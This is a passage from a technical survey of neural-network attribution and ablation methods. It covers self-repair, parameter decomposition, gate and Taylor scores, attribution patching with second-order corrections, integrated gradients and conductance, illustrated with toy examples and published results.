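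Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair generally works this way. They studied how four language models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that supply just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They then moved these neurons gradually from their normal value towards the value for the opposite statement, and measured how much various later components supported the verdict. Within this range, a component's contribution was close to a straight line:

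contribution = own part + γ × λ

A component with a negative γ opposes the main neurons even in the intact model, so it opposes them less as their signal weakens. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines to results at three values of λ and used them to predict results at two others, with typical errors of about 9% of a component's range. They selected the components because they were connected to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not apply to a model as a whole.

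In this experiment, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the components checked. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%, because moving a neuron towards another normal value may not shrink the signal the way deleting the neuron does.

Some backups are harder to detect because they do almost nothing until another component fails. The best-known example is in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads help it write the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three reduces the model's margin in favor of the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Eight other heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum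 of their individual effects.

To find such backups, Gong and colleagues remove each candidate head twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect of removing them grows. This method ranks a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary ablation of single heads and 50% for chance. The result depends on which heads are removed first, since removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups.

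Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, output derivative and individual removal effect as a component that is never needed, so no score computed from these three quantities could distinguish the two. Dormant backups are therefore a more serious problem than components that constantly oppose others, which have a measurable effect in the intact network.

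### Removal effects that do not add up

In trained networks, the effect of removing a group of components can differ greatly from the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Zhang and colleagues saw this in a 152-layer residual network. Resetting all of its ambient layers at once led to poor performance, although resetting any one of them alone had been harmless. When they chose a different group, they could reset about half of the layers with much less damage.

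In a more extreme case, Mishra formed 50 groups of 100 neurons. For each group, he compared the change in loss from removing the whole group with the sum of the changes from removing each neuron individually. All 50 sums were negative, which would mean that removing the neurons improves the model. But removing the whole group increased the loss in 45 cases, so those sums had the wrong sign. Mishra concludes that the effects of individual neurons cancel and that only groups of about 100 or more give reproducible results.

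This explanation warrants caution for two reasons. The typical effect of a single neuron was about 0.00002, below the 0.0001 that Mishra estimates rounding errors alone could produce. Also, according to the study's stated limitations, the neuron scores came from attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate, and failed a check against true ablation. A first-order estimate omits the second-derivative terms that Optimal Brain Damage relies on, which tend to raise the loss when many weights or activations change at once. The sign disagreement may partly reflect errors in the estimates, but it does show that adding up such scores is a poor way to decide whether a group of neurons is safe to delete.

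### Learning which parts can be removed

Testing every combination of components would reveal both backups and cancellation, but it is as impractical as computing exact Shapley values. A neuron or layer may also be the wrong unit to remove, since a network can spread one computation over many neurons and use each neuron for several computations. Parameter decomposition addresses both problems by dividing the weights into new parts and learning which parts the network needs to process each input.

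*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). APD looks for simple parts that add up to the original weights, with few of them needed for any one input. For each input, it estimates how much each part matters from the gradients of the output with respect to the weights. It then keeps only the k parts with the highest scores and trains them to reproduce the original output. APD uses gradients because measuring the effects of removal exactly would require a forward pass for every combination of parts.

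APD therefore has the same weaknesses as gradient scores. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, give this as one reason for replacing APD, since gradient scores are often poor approximations of a part's real effect. APD also needs a lot of memory, because every part is as large as the whole network. It works only if k is close to the right value, which researchers usually don't know in advance.

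Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) defines a part's causal importance as the extent to which one cannot ablate it on a given input without changing the output. The importance g lies between 0 and 1. If g is 0, it should be possible to remove the part completely or partially, in any combination with other unimportant parts. If g is 1, the part has to stay as it is. SPD tests this by multiplying each part by a random number

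m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is drawn evenly from 0 to 1, so m lies between g and 1. A small neural network for each part predicts g from how strongly the part responds to the input.

Each part is a matrix formed by multiplying a column of numbers by a row, which is the simplest kind of non-zero matrix. Training minimises

weight error + β₁ × output error + β₂ × layerwise output error + β₃ × Σgᵖ

The first term makes the parts add up to the original weights. The second compares the original output with the output after randomly ablating all layers, and the third does the same with one layer ablated at a time, which is less noisy. The last term pushes every importance towards zero, because otherwise the method could rate every part as essential. The constants β₁, β₂, β₃ and p set the balance between these terms.

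This definition distinguishes parts that can replace each other from parts that are both necessary, which the Shapley values could not do for the two functions in the previous section. In y = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1, removing either part alone has no effect. But if both importances were zero, random ablation would often shrink both parts enough to push the output below 1, so the minimum total importance is 1. In y = ab, shrinking either part changes the output, so both need an importance of 1, for a total of 2.

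Causal importance does not measure the size of a contribution. In the three-block network, the weights of blocks 1 and 3 both have an importance of 1, because any reduction in either changes the output, even though removing block 1 has twice the effect. The idle block correctly gets 0. For redundant parts, the result also depends on the penalty. With p below 1, the solution with the lowest penalty for min(1, a + b) gives one part an importance of 1 and the other 0, and the choice between them is arbitrary. With p = 2, it gives each part 0.5.

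Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose internal mechanisms they largely knew. In one, five input features share two dimensions, and each column of the weight matrix handles one feature. SPD recovered the direction of every column almost perfectly and its length to within about 1%, while APD's parts were about 10% too short. They then inserted a layer that only copies its input. APD failed on this network, but SPD found the five original parts and two more for the copying layer. The network needs that layer on almost every input because there is no shortcut around it.

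In a harder test, a network used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. SPD correctly found one part for each function in the weights entering the neurons. It divided the weights leaving the neurons into 50 parts that always worked together, whereas APD had split them into 100. Bushnaq and colleagues believe APD's result was wrong because of a poor choice of k. SPD is also sensitive to the size of its penalty on importance. Too small a penalty leaves many unnecessary parts active, and too large a penalty distorts the output.

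### Parameter decomposition in a language model

Random ablation may miss a rare combination that does serious damage. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore also use gradients to search for the masks that increase the output error most. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), still lets each multiplier vary only between the part's importance and 1. Its objective has five terms: the output error under random ablation, the output error under adversarial ablation, and penalties on importance, on parts that many inputs use, and on any difference between the sum of the parts and the original weights.

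This stricter test matters for parts that cancel each other. If one part adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3, removing both has no effect, so a method that removes all supposedly unimportant parts together could discard them. VPD has to mark both as important, because removing only one of them would change the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They divided its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, the model needed 205 of these, or about 2%, at each position in a text.

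The original model has a prediction loss of 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all the learned parts present, 2.84 with random ablation, and 2.94 with only the parts whose importance is above zero. The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the selected parts reproduce much of its behaviour but miss a substantial amount of what it learned later.

The adversarial tests show a clearer weakness. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and ablated predictions rises from 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging masks to 25.3 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every attack, but accept that this one does not withstand 160 steps. Some combinations of parts with low importance scores therefore still strongly affect the output.

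## Estimating the effect of removal from a single gradient

Removing each component in turn takes at least one forward pass per component, which requires too much computation for a model with billions of neurons. One backward pass gives the gradients at every component. Multiplying each gradient by the change that removal would make to the component's output gives an estimate of the effect of removing that component.

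### A gate on each component

Suppose we multiply what a residual block adds to its input by a number α, a gate like the ones in ReZero:

block output = h + αF(h)

With α = 1 the network is unchanged, and with α = 0 the block is gone. The derivative of the network's output with respect to α, taken at α = 1, is the rate at which the output changes as the gate starts to close. If this rate stayed the same all the way to zero, closing the gate would lower the output by exactly the derivative. By the chain rule, the derivative is

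(output gradient at the block's output) · F(h)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Nobody has to build the gate, because an ordinary forward pass supplies F(h) and an ordinary backward pass supplies the gradient. The same formula works for a neuron, where it becomes the gradient times the activation.

| Block | Output gradient at its output | Amount it adds | Product | Measured removal effect on the output |
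|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The estimates, like the weight times its output gradient, are exact here because the output is linear in each gate. In a real network they are first-order estimates, and their accuracy depends on how much the gradient changes as the gate closes.

### Relevance in *Skeletonization*

In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, used this idea to decide which neurons to trim from a trained network. They define a neuron's relevance as the network's error without the neuron minus its error with it. They decided against judging a neuron by its outgoing weights because large weights can cancel each other or lead to neurons that are already saturated and hardly respond. A neuron with large weights may also have nearly the same activation for every input, in which case a constant could replace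 it.

Measuring this for n neurons on p training examples takes about n × p runs. To avoid that, Mozer and Smolensky put a gate on each neuron and approximate:

relevance = E(α = 0) − E(α = 1) ≈ −∂E/∂α, evaluated at α = 1

Here E is the error, and the sign is negative because removal lowers the gate. They found the derivative fluctuated strongly during training, so they used a running average that gives the newest value a weight of 0.2.

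In one test, a network had four inputs, A to D. Input A alone determined the correct answer, but B and C were also correlated with the answer. After training, the weights from A, B and C were 3.15, 1.23 and 0.83, which reflects the correlations. The estimated relevance was 0.46 for A and close to zero for the others, and measuring it directly gave the same pattern. In another test, a network had to tell two groups of toy trains apart using seven features, two of which were enough. Repeatedly removing the least relevant input and retraining left a sufficient pair in all 100 runs. Removing inputs at random would succeed 9.5% of the time.

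### Why the loss estimate can be zero or have the wrong sign

Mozer and Smolensky trained their networks with squared error but computed relevance from the absolute difference between output and target. With squared error, the estimate can fail when the output is correct. In the three-block network, the output is correct when the target is 4.5, so every loss gradient is zero. The estimated effect of removing any block is therefore zero, even though removing block 1 or block 3 raises the loss.

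An estimate from a single gradient omits the second-order term that Optimal Brain Damage relies on. If a block has only one weight, closing its gate is the same as setting that weight to zero, so this term equals the weight's saliency.

| Target | Block removed | First-order estimate | Second-order term | Sum | Measured change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
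| 4 | 1 | −1.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.75 | 1.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

With a target of 4, the first-order estimate predicts that removing block 1 would lower the loss by 1.5. This is impossible, because the loss is only 0.125 before removal and cannot be negative.

Absolute error avoids the vanishing gradient because its slope stays at 1 or −1 however small the error gets. If the target is 4.6, just above the output, the absolute-error estimate for block 1 is 3, which is exact. The squared-error estimate is 0.3, but the true rise in loss is 4.8. However, absolute error works only if removing the block does not move the output across the target. With a target of 4, the estimate for block 1 is −3 and the true change is +2. Mozer and Smolensky avoided this problem because their outputs lay between −1 and 1 and their targets were always −1 or 1, so the output could never pass the target.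 The absolute error then equals 1 − target × output, so its gradient is the gradient of the output, up to sign.

In one experiment, changing the error function reversed which of two hidden neurons had the higher estimated relevance. The network had four on/off inputs, A, B, C and D, which gave 16 possible examples. It had to answer yes when A and B were both on (the rule) and when all four inputs were off (the exception). One hidden neuron learned the rule and the other learned the exception. Over 100 runs, the average relevance with absolute error was 1.49 for the rule neuron and 0.17 for the exception neuron. With squared error, it was 0.029 and 0.033. The network learns the exception last, so at the end of training the error on that example is much larger than on the other 15, and it dominates the squared-error gradient.

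### Taylor scores and GateProbe

Pruning research calls first-order estimates of this kind Taylor scores, after the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there. For a single weight, the estimate is the weight times its loss gradient. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to turn this product into a score for a whole block. The paper's Taylor score sums each weight's products over the calibration data, takes the absolute value of each sum, and adds these values across the block. Its Fisher score squares each product before adding, so products with opposite signs cannot cancel.

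They propose a third score, GateProbe, which returns to Mozer and Smolensky's gate but places it on an entire block:

GateProbe score = average over examples of |(loss gradient at the block's output) · F(h)|

Taking the absolute value before averaging makes a difference when errors have opposite signs. Suppose the three-block network sees x = 1 twice, once with a target of 4 and once with a target of 5. The errors are 0.5 and −0.5, so each weight's products cancel and all three Taylor scores are zero. The GateProbe scores are 1.5, 0 and 0.75. Removing the blocks would raise the average loss by 4.5, 0 and 1.125, so GateProbe gets the order right, though not the amounts. (As Sun and colleagues write the algorithm, it takes the absolute value once per batch, so examples within a batch can still cancel.)

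The absolute value also discards the sign. Sun and colleagues interpret a high score as evidence that removing the block would raise the loss a lot, but a block whose removal would lower the loss can score just as high.

Sun and colleagues tested the scores on models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. One of these, π0.5, has 18 language blocks. They removed the blocks with the lowest scores, retrained the rest, and measured how often the model completed simulated tasks on the LIBERO benchmark. The full model succeeded 91.7% of the time.

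| Language blocks removed | GateProbe | Taylor | Fisher | Measured effect of removing each block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 18 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 91.8% | 89.6% |
| 12 of 18 | 92.1% | 92.0% | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| 16 of 18 | 92.2% | 85.2% | 92.2% | 87.2% |
| 17 of 18 | 88.7% | 84.4% | 88.7% | 88.7% |

GateProbe is best or nearly best in every row. Sun and colleagues report leads of 3.9 and 4.3 percentage points when 16 or 17 blocks are removed, but the Fisher score led to the same choice of blocks in both cases, so these are leads over the next score that led to a different choice. Rules that use no score also did well. Removing every second block gave 93.3%, and keeping only the first and last gave 91.0%, which is better than the results of most scores with two blocks left.

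The last column of the table ranks blocks by the actual increase in loss when each one is removed, which is the quantity GateProbe estimates. This ranking does worse than GateProbe's in three of the four rows, so GateProbe's success cannot come from predicting removal effects accurately. Sun and colleagues distinguish a block's importance, the immediate damage from removing it, from its recoverability, the performance after retraining. Their experiment tests recoverability, so it provides little evidence about whether the gradient estimates a block's contribution to the current network. GateProbe does run faster, taking 25 seconds on their hardware compared with 161 seconds for removing each block in turn.

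### Attribution patching

Closing a gate replaces a component's output with zero. Activation patching instead uses the activation from a matched input, and attribution patching is the first-order estimate of its effect:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · (output gradient at a)

Here a is the component's activation on the original input and a′ is its activation on the matched input. In the three-block network, patching in block 1's activation from the input −1 changes what the block adds from 2 to −2. Multiplying this change by the gradient gives an estimate of −4 × 1.5 = −6, which agrees with the fall of 6 measured earlier. Setting a′ to zero gives the gate estimate again, but with a minus sign because the formula now estimates the change in the output.

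*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of attribution patching, which Neel Nanda had proposed for language models in 2022. For a given pair of prompts, attribution patching scores every component with two forward passes and one backward pass. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, a prompt of 1,024 tokens has 2.7 billion components if each neuron is counted separately at each token position.

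Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching as a filter, then checking the highest-ranked components with real patches. Underestimates are more serious than overestimates in this procedure, because the check exposes overestimates but may never reach an important component with a low score. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of underestimates.

The first-order estimate can fail when attention is saturated. An attention head turns its scores for different positions into weights with a softmax, which is almost flat when one score is much higher than the rest. Suppose a head attends to two positions and the first scores 8 higher than the second. The attention weight on the first position is 0.9997, and its derivative with respect to the score gap is only 0.0003. If a patch changes the gap to −2, the first-order estimate is that the weight falls by 0.003. It actually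 falls by 0.88, to 0.12, so the estimate is more than 260 times too small.

The other cause is cancellation, where later layers may undo most of a component's direct effect, as in self-repair. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues found that two of the neurons in Pythia-12B whose effects attribution patching underestimated most had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

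Their improved method, AtP\*, includes a fix for each problem. For queries and keys, which determine the attention scores, it recomputes the softmax with the patched value and uses the gradient only for the layers after the softmax. In the example, it would therefore use the true change of −0.88. For all queries and keys together, this adds less computation than two forward passes.

To deal with cancellation, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution. It adds the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the component in the cancellation example is in the first of three layers and its indirect effect runs through the second. Blocking the three layers in turn gives estimates of 0, 1 and 0.01, so the score is 1.01/2 = 0.505. This is five times the true total effect,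 but it is good enough for a filter because the component no longer looks negligible.

On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching identified the most important components with less compute than any alternative they tried, and that AtP\* missed fewer of them. In the attention test they show, most of the improvement came from the softmax repair. The repair for cancellation helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. The repairs don't guarantee that every important component is found, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on the largest effect they could have missed.

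### The second-order error

*When Attribution Patching Lies* treats the error more generally. If δ is the change in the activation, a′ − a, then

true effect = attribution patching estimate + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the component's activation. The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L limits how fast the second derivatives change along the way from a to a′. Halving δ therefore reduces the second-order term to a quarter and the limit on the remainder to an eighth.

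To identify estimates that are likely to be wrong, the paper defines a reliability score:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |attribution patching estimate|

A high R means low reliability, despite the score's name. If R is well below 1, the second-order term is small compared with the estimate, but if R is above 1, the term can reverse the estimate's sign. In the three-block network with a target of 4, R for the loss is 4.5/1.5 = 3 for block 1 and 1.125/0.75 = 1.5 for block 3, and both estimates have the wrong sign. When the estimate is exactly zero, as with a target of 4.5, R has no finite value and the method flags the component automatically.

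Finding all of H would take far too much computation, but the correction needs only Hδ, which a second backward pass can compute. One computes the gradient g, multiplies it by δ to get a single number, and differentiates that number with respect to the activation. For block 1 with a target of 4, δ is −2. The loss gradient g rises by 2.25 for each unit increase in the activation, so differentiating −2g gives −4.5. Multiplying by δ again gives 9, and half of that is the 4.5 in the table above. In practice, the corrected estimate takes a little under three times as long as attribution patching.

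### Where the curvature comes from

According to *When Attribution Patching Lies*, most of the error comes from the layers after the component, and corrections based on the component's own non-linearity therefore cannot work. Its evidence comes from neurons patched before their activation function f. If z is the neuron's input, a = f(z) its activation and M the output being measured, the chain rule gives

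d²M/dz² = (dM/da) f″(z) + (d²M/da²) f′(z)²

The first term contains the curvature of the neuron's own function, f″(z), and the second contains the curvature of everything downstream. Across three model families, the total on the left was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z), and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with f″(z) produced errors above 750%, which was worse than leaving them uncorrected.

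This comparison leaves out the factor dM/da, which differs from neuron to neuron, so the correlation could be low even if all the curvature were local. Other results in the paper suggest that most of the error arises in the neuron's activation function. In Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching is 35.2% for neurons patched before the activation function and 4.3% for neurons patched after it, even though the downstream layers are the same. In Pythia-2.8B, the figures are 35.4% and 6.2%. Kramár and colleagues patch neurons after the activation function because this makes the relationship more linear.

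The paper's conclusion is much more likely to hold for attention heads. The paper patches a head's output, which first passes through a linear projection, so all the curvature must come after that projection. The correction doesn't depend on where the curvature comes from, because H includes both sources.

### How much the correction helps

The main tests use attention heads and three tasks. The names task is the one with Mary and John. In the years task, the model has to give a year later than a given one, and in the facts task it has to complete a factual statement. The errors below are averages over the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Five steps" means dividing δ into five equal parts and recomputing the gradient and the correction at the start of each.

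| Task | Model | Attribution patching | With correction | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Names | Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Names | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Names | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Names | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Years | GPT-2 | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Years | Pythia-410M | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% |
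| Years | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Facts | Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Facts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% |
| Facts | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Facts | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Facts | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well on the names task in most models, but much less well on facts, where errors of 32% to 64% remain even with five steps. The paper claims that a single correction cuts the top-five error for attention heads by 72% to 90%, but those figures match the drop in its median error over all heads, which in GPT-2 falls from 5.1% to 1.3%. Most heads have small errors that are easy to correct. The heads with the largest effects, which researchers usually care about most, improve less.

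In Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error on names. The patches there are so large that the second derivatives at the starting point no longer approximate the function's behavior well, so the correction overshoots. Smaller steps help because they follow the function as it curves. According to the paper's analysis, the upper bound on the error falls with the square of the number of steps.

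In the saturated attention head, the softmax is so flat at a gap of 8 that its second derivative is tiny too. Adding the second-order term raises the estimated fall in attention only from 0.003 to 0.02, far below 0.88. The five-step correction also uses derivatives at gaps of 6, 4, 2 and 0, where the curve is steeper, and this brings the estimate to 0.95. Integrated gradients also evaluates the gradient at several points. With equal compute, the two methods tied on seven of nine tasks, and the five-step correction did better on the other two.

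The paper also compares the single correction with AtP\* on Pythia-410M. The median error for attention heads was 4.4% with plain attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP\* and 1.0% with the correction. The comparison may not be fair to the original AtP\*, because the paper uses its own version, and its description of the repair for cancellation doesn't match the one by Kramár and colleagues.

The reliability score is useful for deciding which estimates to check, though it raises many false alarms. Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. On the names task in GPT-2, correcting only the components above a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component, with 28% of the computation.

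One GPT-2 head that detects repeated words has a true effect of 0.765 on the names task, making it the seventh most important of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates its effect at 0.174 and ranks it 27th, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 would miss it. The head's reliability score of 1.32 indicates that this estimate is unreliable. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404, still about half the true effect, and the rank to 12th. It hardly changes the overall ranking of the 144 heads, so it mainly helps with heads near the cut-off.

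The paper's tests used models of up to 9 billion parameters and mostly patches that change a single token. The correction estimates the effect of patching one component at a time. Patching two together adds interaction terms, and computing these for every pair would take a number of passes that grows with the square of the number of components. The paper also describes a faster version that processes all components in one joint calculation. As described, this version would include some of the interaction terms in each component's correction, even though they are not part of that component's individual effect.

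### Learning the error from a few exact patches

Measuring the actual effect of patching a few components can also improve the estimates for the components that were not patched. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that on a single prompt, the errors in the estimates for many components have the same sign. One would expect this for a squared-error loss at its minimum, where removal can only raise the loss and the first-order estimate is always zero. The paper found it for a different measure, the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers.

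The method patches a small, representative sample of components, takes the median error of their estimates, and adds it to the estimates for all the components it hasn't patched. It uses the rest of its computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact patches per layer of 14,336 neurons, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

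Errors also recur from one prompt to the next. In a demonstration on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and the same ones had large errors on new prompts. To estimate a component's average effect over many prompts of the same task, Zhang and colleagues therefore measure its average error on a few prompts and add that to the average estimate for the remaining prompts. In two Qwen models, this correction cut the error in the average effects by 75% to 79% on factual statements, without any exact patches on the new prompts.

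Correcting for a component's average error does not help if the error is +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, because the average is zero. The component is still worth patching on each prompt where its effect matters. Zhang and colleagues therefore predict the size of the remaining error separately from its sign and use the size to choose which components to patch. They project that this is worthwhile only in long analyses, of up to tens of thousands of prompts, because learning which components to choose requires many exact patches in advance.

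## Attribution along a path from a reference input

The estimates so far mostly use the gradient at a single operating point, but for some functions that point provides no useful information. The function y = min(1, a + b) is flat around a = b = 1, so its gradient and second derivatives are zero there, and no correction computed at that point can help. The output responds to a and b only while their sum is below 1. Path methods find this response by following the output from a reference input, where the features of interest count as absent, to the actual input.

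### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients, the best-known path method, in 2017. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the attribution to input i as

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the chosen output, x is the actual input and x′ is the reference. The derivative is the output's gradient at x′ + α(x − x′), a point that moves in a straight line from the reference to the input as α goes from 0 to 1. The integral is the average gradient along this line. In practice, one averages the gradient over a limited number of points, each of which needs a backward pass.

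For y = min(1, a + b), take (0, 0) as the reference and (1, 1) as the input. At a fraction α of the way along the straight line from the reference to the input, a and b both equal α, so their sum is 2α. In the first half of the path, the sum is below 1 and the gradient with respect to a is 1. In the second half, the output stays at 1 and the gradient is 0. The average gradient is therefore one half, and multiplying it by the change in a, which is 1, gives a an attribution of one half. By symmetry, b also gets one half.

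The two attributions add up to 1, which is F(x) − F(x′), the change in output from the reference to the input. This property, called completeness, follows from the chain rule. A small step dα along the line changes the output by the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ × dα over all the inputs. Over the whole line, these changes add up to F(x) − F(x′), and each input's terms add up to its attribution.

Integrated gradients agrees with the Shapley value here and in y = ab, so its scores also don't distinguish redundant parts from parts that are both necessary. The two methods disagree for y = a²b on the same path, where the average gradients are 2/3 for a and 1/3 for b, but the Shapley values are 1/2 each. This is because Shapley values depend only on whether a and b are present or absent, not on how the output behaves in between.

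### Conductance

Integrated gradients scores inputs, while the components in question are usually inside the network. Dhamdhere and colleagues extend the method to a hidden neuron h by counting only the part of the derivative that passes through h:

conductance of h = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h × ∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

The factor ∂F/∂h is the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron's activation, and ∂h/∂xᵢ is the derivative of that activation with respect to input feature i. Backpropagating from the output only as far as the neuron's layer gives the first factor but not the second. A neuron therefore has a large conductance only if its activation changes along the path from the reference input and the output responds to that change.

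Leaving out the upstream derivative, ∂h/∂x, can reverse the sign of a hidden unit's attribution. Suppose a first layer computes h = −x and a second layer outputs F = h. Moving x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1, and the conductance of h is −1. Internal influence, an earlier score, averages only ∂F/∂h along the path, which gives +1.

Multiplying the activation by the gradient at the operating point, as the gate estimate does, can get the size wrong. If the output is max(0, h − 1) and h rises from 0 to 1.1, the output rises by 0.1. The gradient at the end is 1, so activation times gradient is 1.1, eleven times too much. The conductance is 0.1, because the gradient is zero for most of the way. (Dhamdhere and colleagues put the input just below 1 in their version of this example. The gradient there is zero, so the overshoot appears only above 1.)

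The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′). This follows from the completeness of integrated gradients, because the derivative of the output with respect to an input is the sum of the parts that pass through each neuron in the layer. Each layer of the three-block network has a single activation, so that activation's conductance equals the whole difference. The results below use a reference of x = 0.

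| Activation | Upstream derivative | Downstream derivative | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| After block 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| After block 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| After block 3 | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

Conductance can rank units only within the same layer, so it cannot compare layers in series. The activations leaving block 1 and those leaving the idle block 2 have the same conductance, just as every layer had the same total of weight times gradient. In the earlier network, which computes 3 × ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), the two hidden neurons are in the same layer, and their conductances at x = 1 are 6 and −1.

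One of two ways to score a whole residual block is to treat what the block adds and what its shortcut carries as parallel units. The additions from blocks 1, 2 and 3 then have conductances of 3, 0 and 1.5, and each block's shortcut has the rest of the 4.5. These conductances equal the effects of removing the blocks, but only because this network is linear.

The other way is to use the network with its blocks turned off as the reference, instead of an input of zero. Each block gets a gate α, and all the gates open together from 0 to 1 while the input stays at 1. The output along this path is (1 + 2α)(1 + 0.5α). Integrating the gradient with respect to each gate gives 2.5 for block 1, 0 for block 2 and 1 for block 3, which are the Shapley values. The change of reference alone makes it possible to compare blocks in series.

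Conductance also excludes anything already present at the reference. If block 2 added 5 to every input, the output would be 7.5 at x = 0 and 12 at x = 1. Every layer would still receive 4.5, and the constant would get no credit.

### A control-theoretic version

Control engineers describe a system by how easily its inputs can move its internal state and how strongly that state affects its output. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, applies this pair of ideas to neural networks. The method uses derivatives at one operating point, without a path or a reference. It places all hidden activations in one long list and collects their derivatives with respect to the input in a matrix B, and the derivatives of the output with respect to them in a matrix C. It then computes the product

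BBᵀCᵀC

and finds the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. A neuron's importance depends on how much it takes part in the most stretched directions.

B is an upstream derivative, and C should be a downstream one, as in conductance. But Moon sets C to zero for every hidden layer except the last, on the grounds that earlier layers have no direct influence on the output. This omits the influence they have through later layers.

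The consequences are visible in Moon's first example, which has one input, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. With a single input, B is a single column and is always the only eigenvector that matters. C then multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking depends only on how strongly each neuron responds to the input. The last column of the table below uses the example's published weights and derivatives to fill in the missing downstream derivatives.

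| Neuron | Upstream derivative | Moon's importance score | Upstream × full downstream derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first | 0.740 | 0.191 | 0.200 |
| Layer 1, second | −0.238 | 0.020 | 0.088 |
| Layer 2, first | 0.464 | 0.075 | 0.320 |
| Layer 2, second | 0.073 | 0.002 | −0.032 |

The values for each layer in the last column add up to 0.288, the derivative of the whole network. The second neuron in layer 1 accounts for about 31% of that derivative, but its importance score is only about a tenth of its neighbour's. The score also doesn't show that the second neuron in layer 2 contributes with the opposite sign to the others. With several inputs, C can affect the ranking, but the score still omits the downstream derivatives of the earlier layers. Moon tests the method only on two tiny networks and offers it as a starting point for others to refine.

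### Contributions inside an image classifier

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) combine both derivatives in a network of realistic size. Their method, CODEC, builds on the observation that an activation reflects what a neuron responds to but not how it affects the output. A strongly active neuron may be lowering the score of the class the network chooses.

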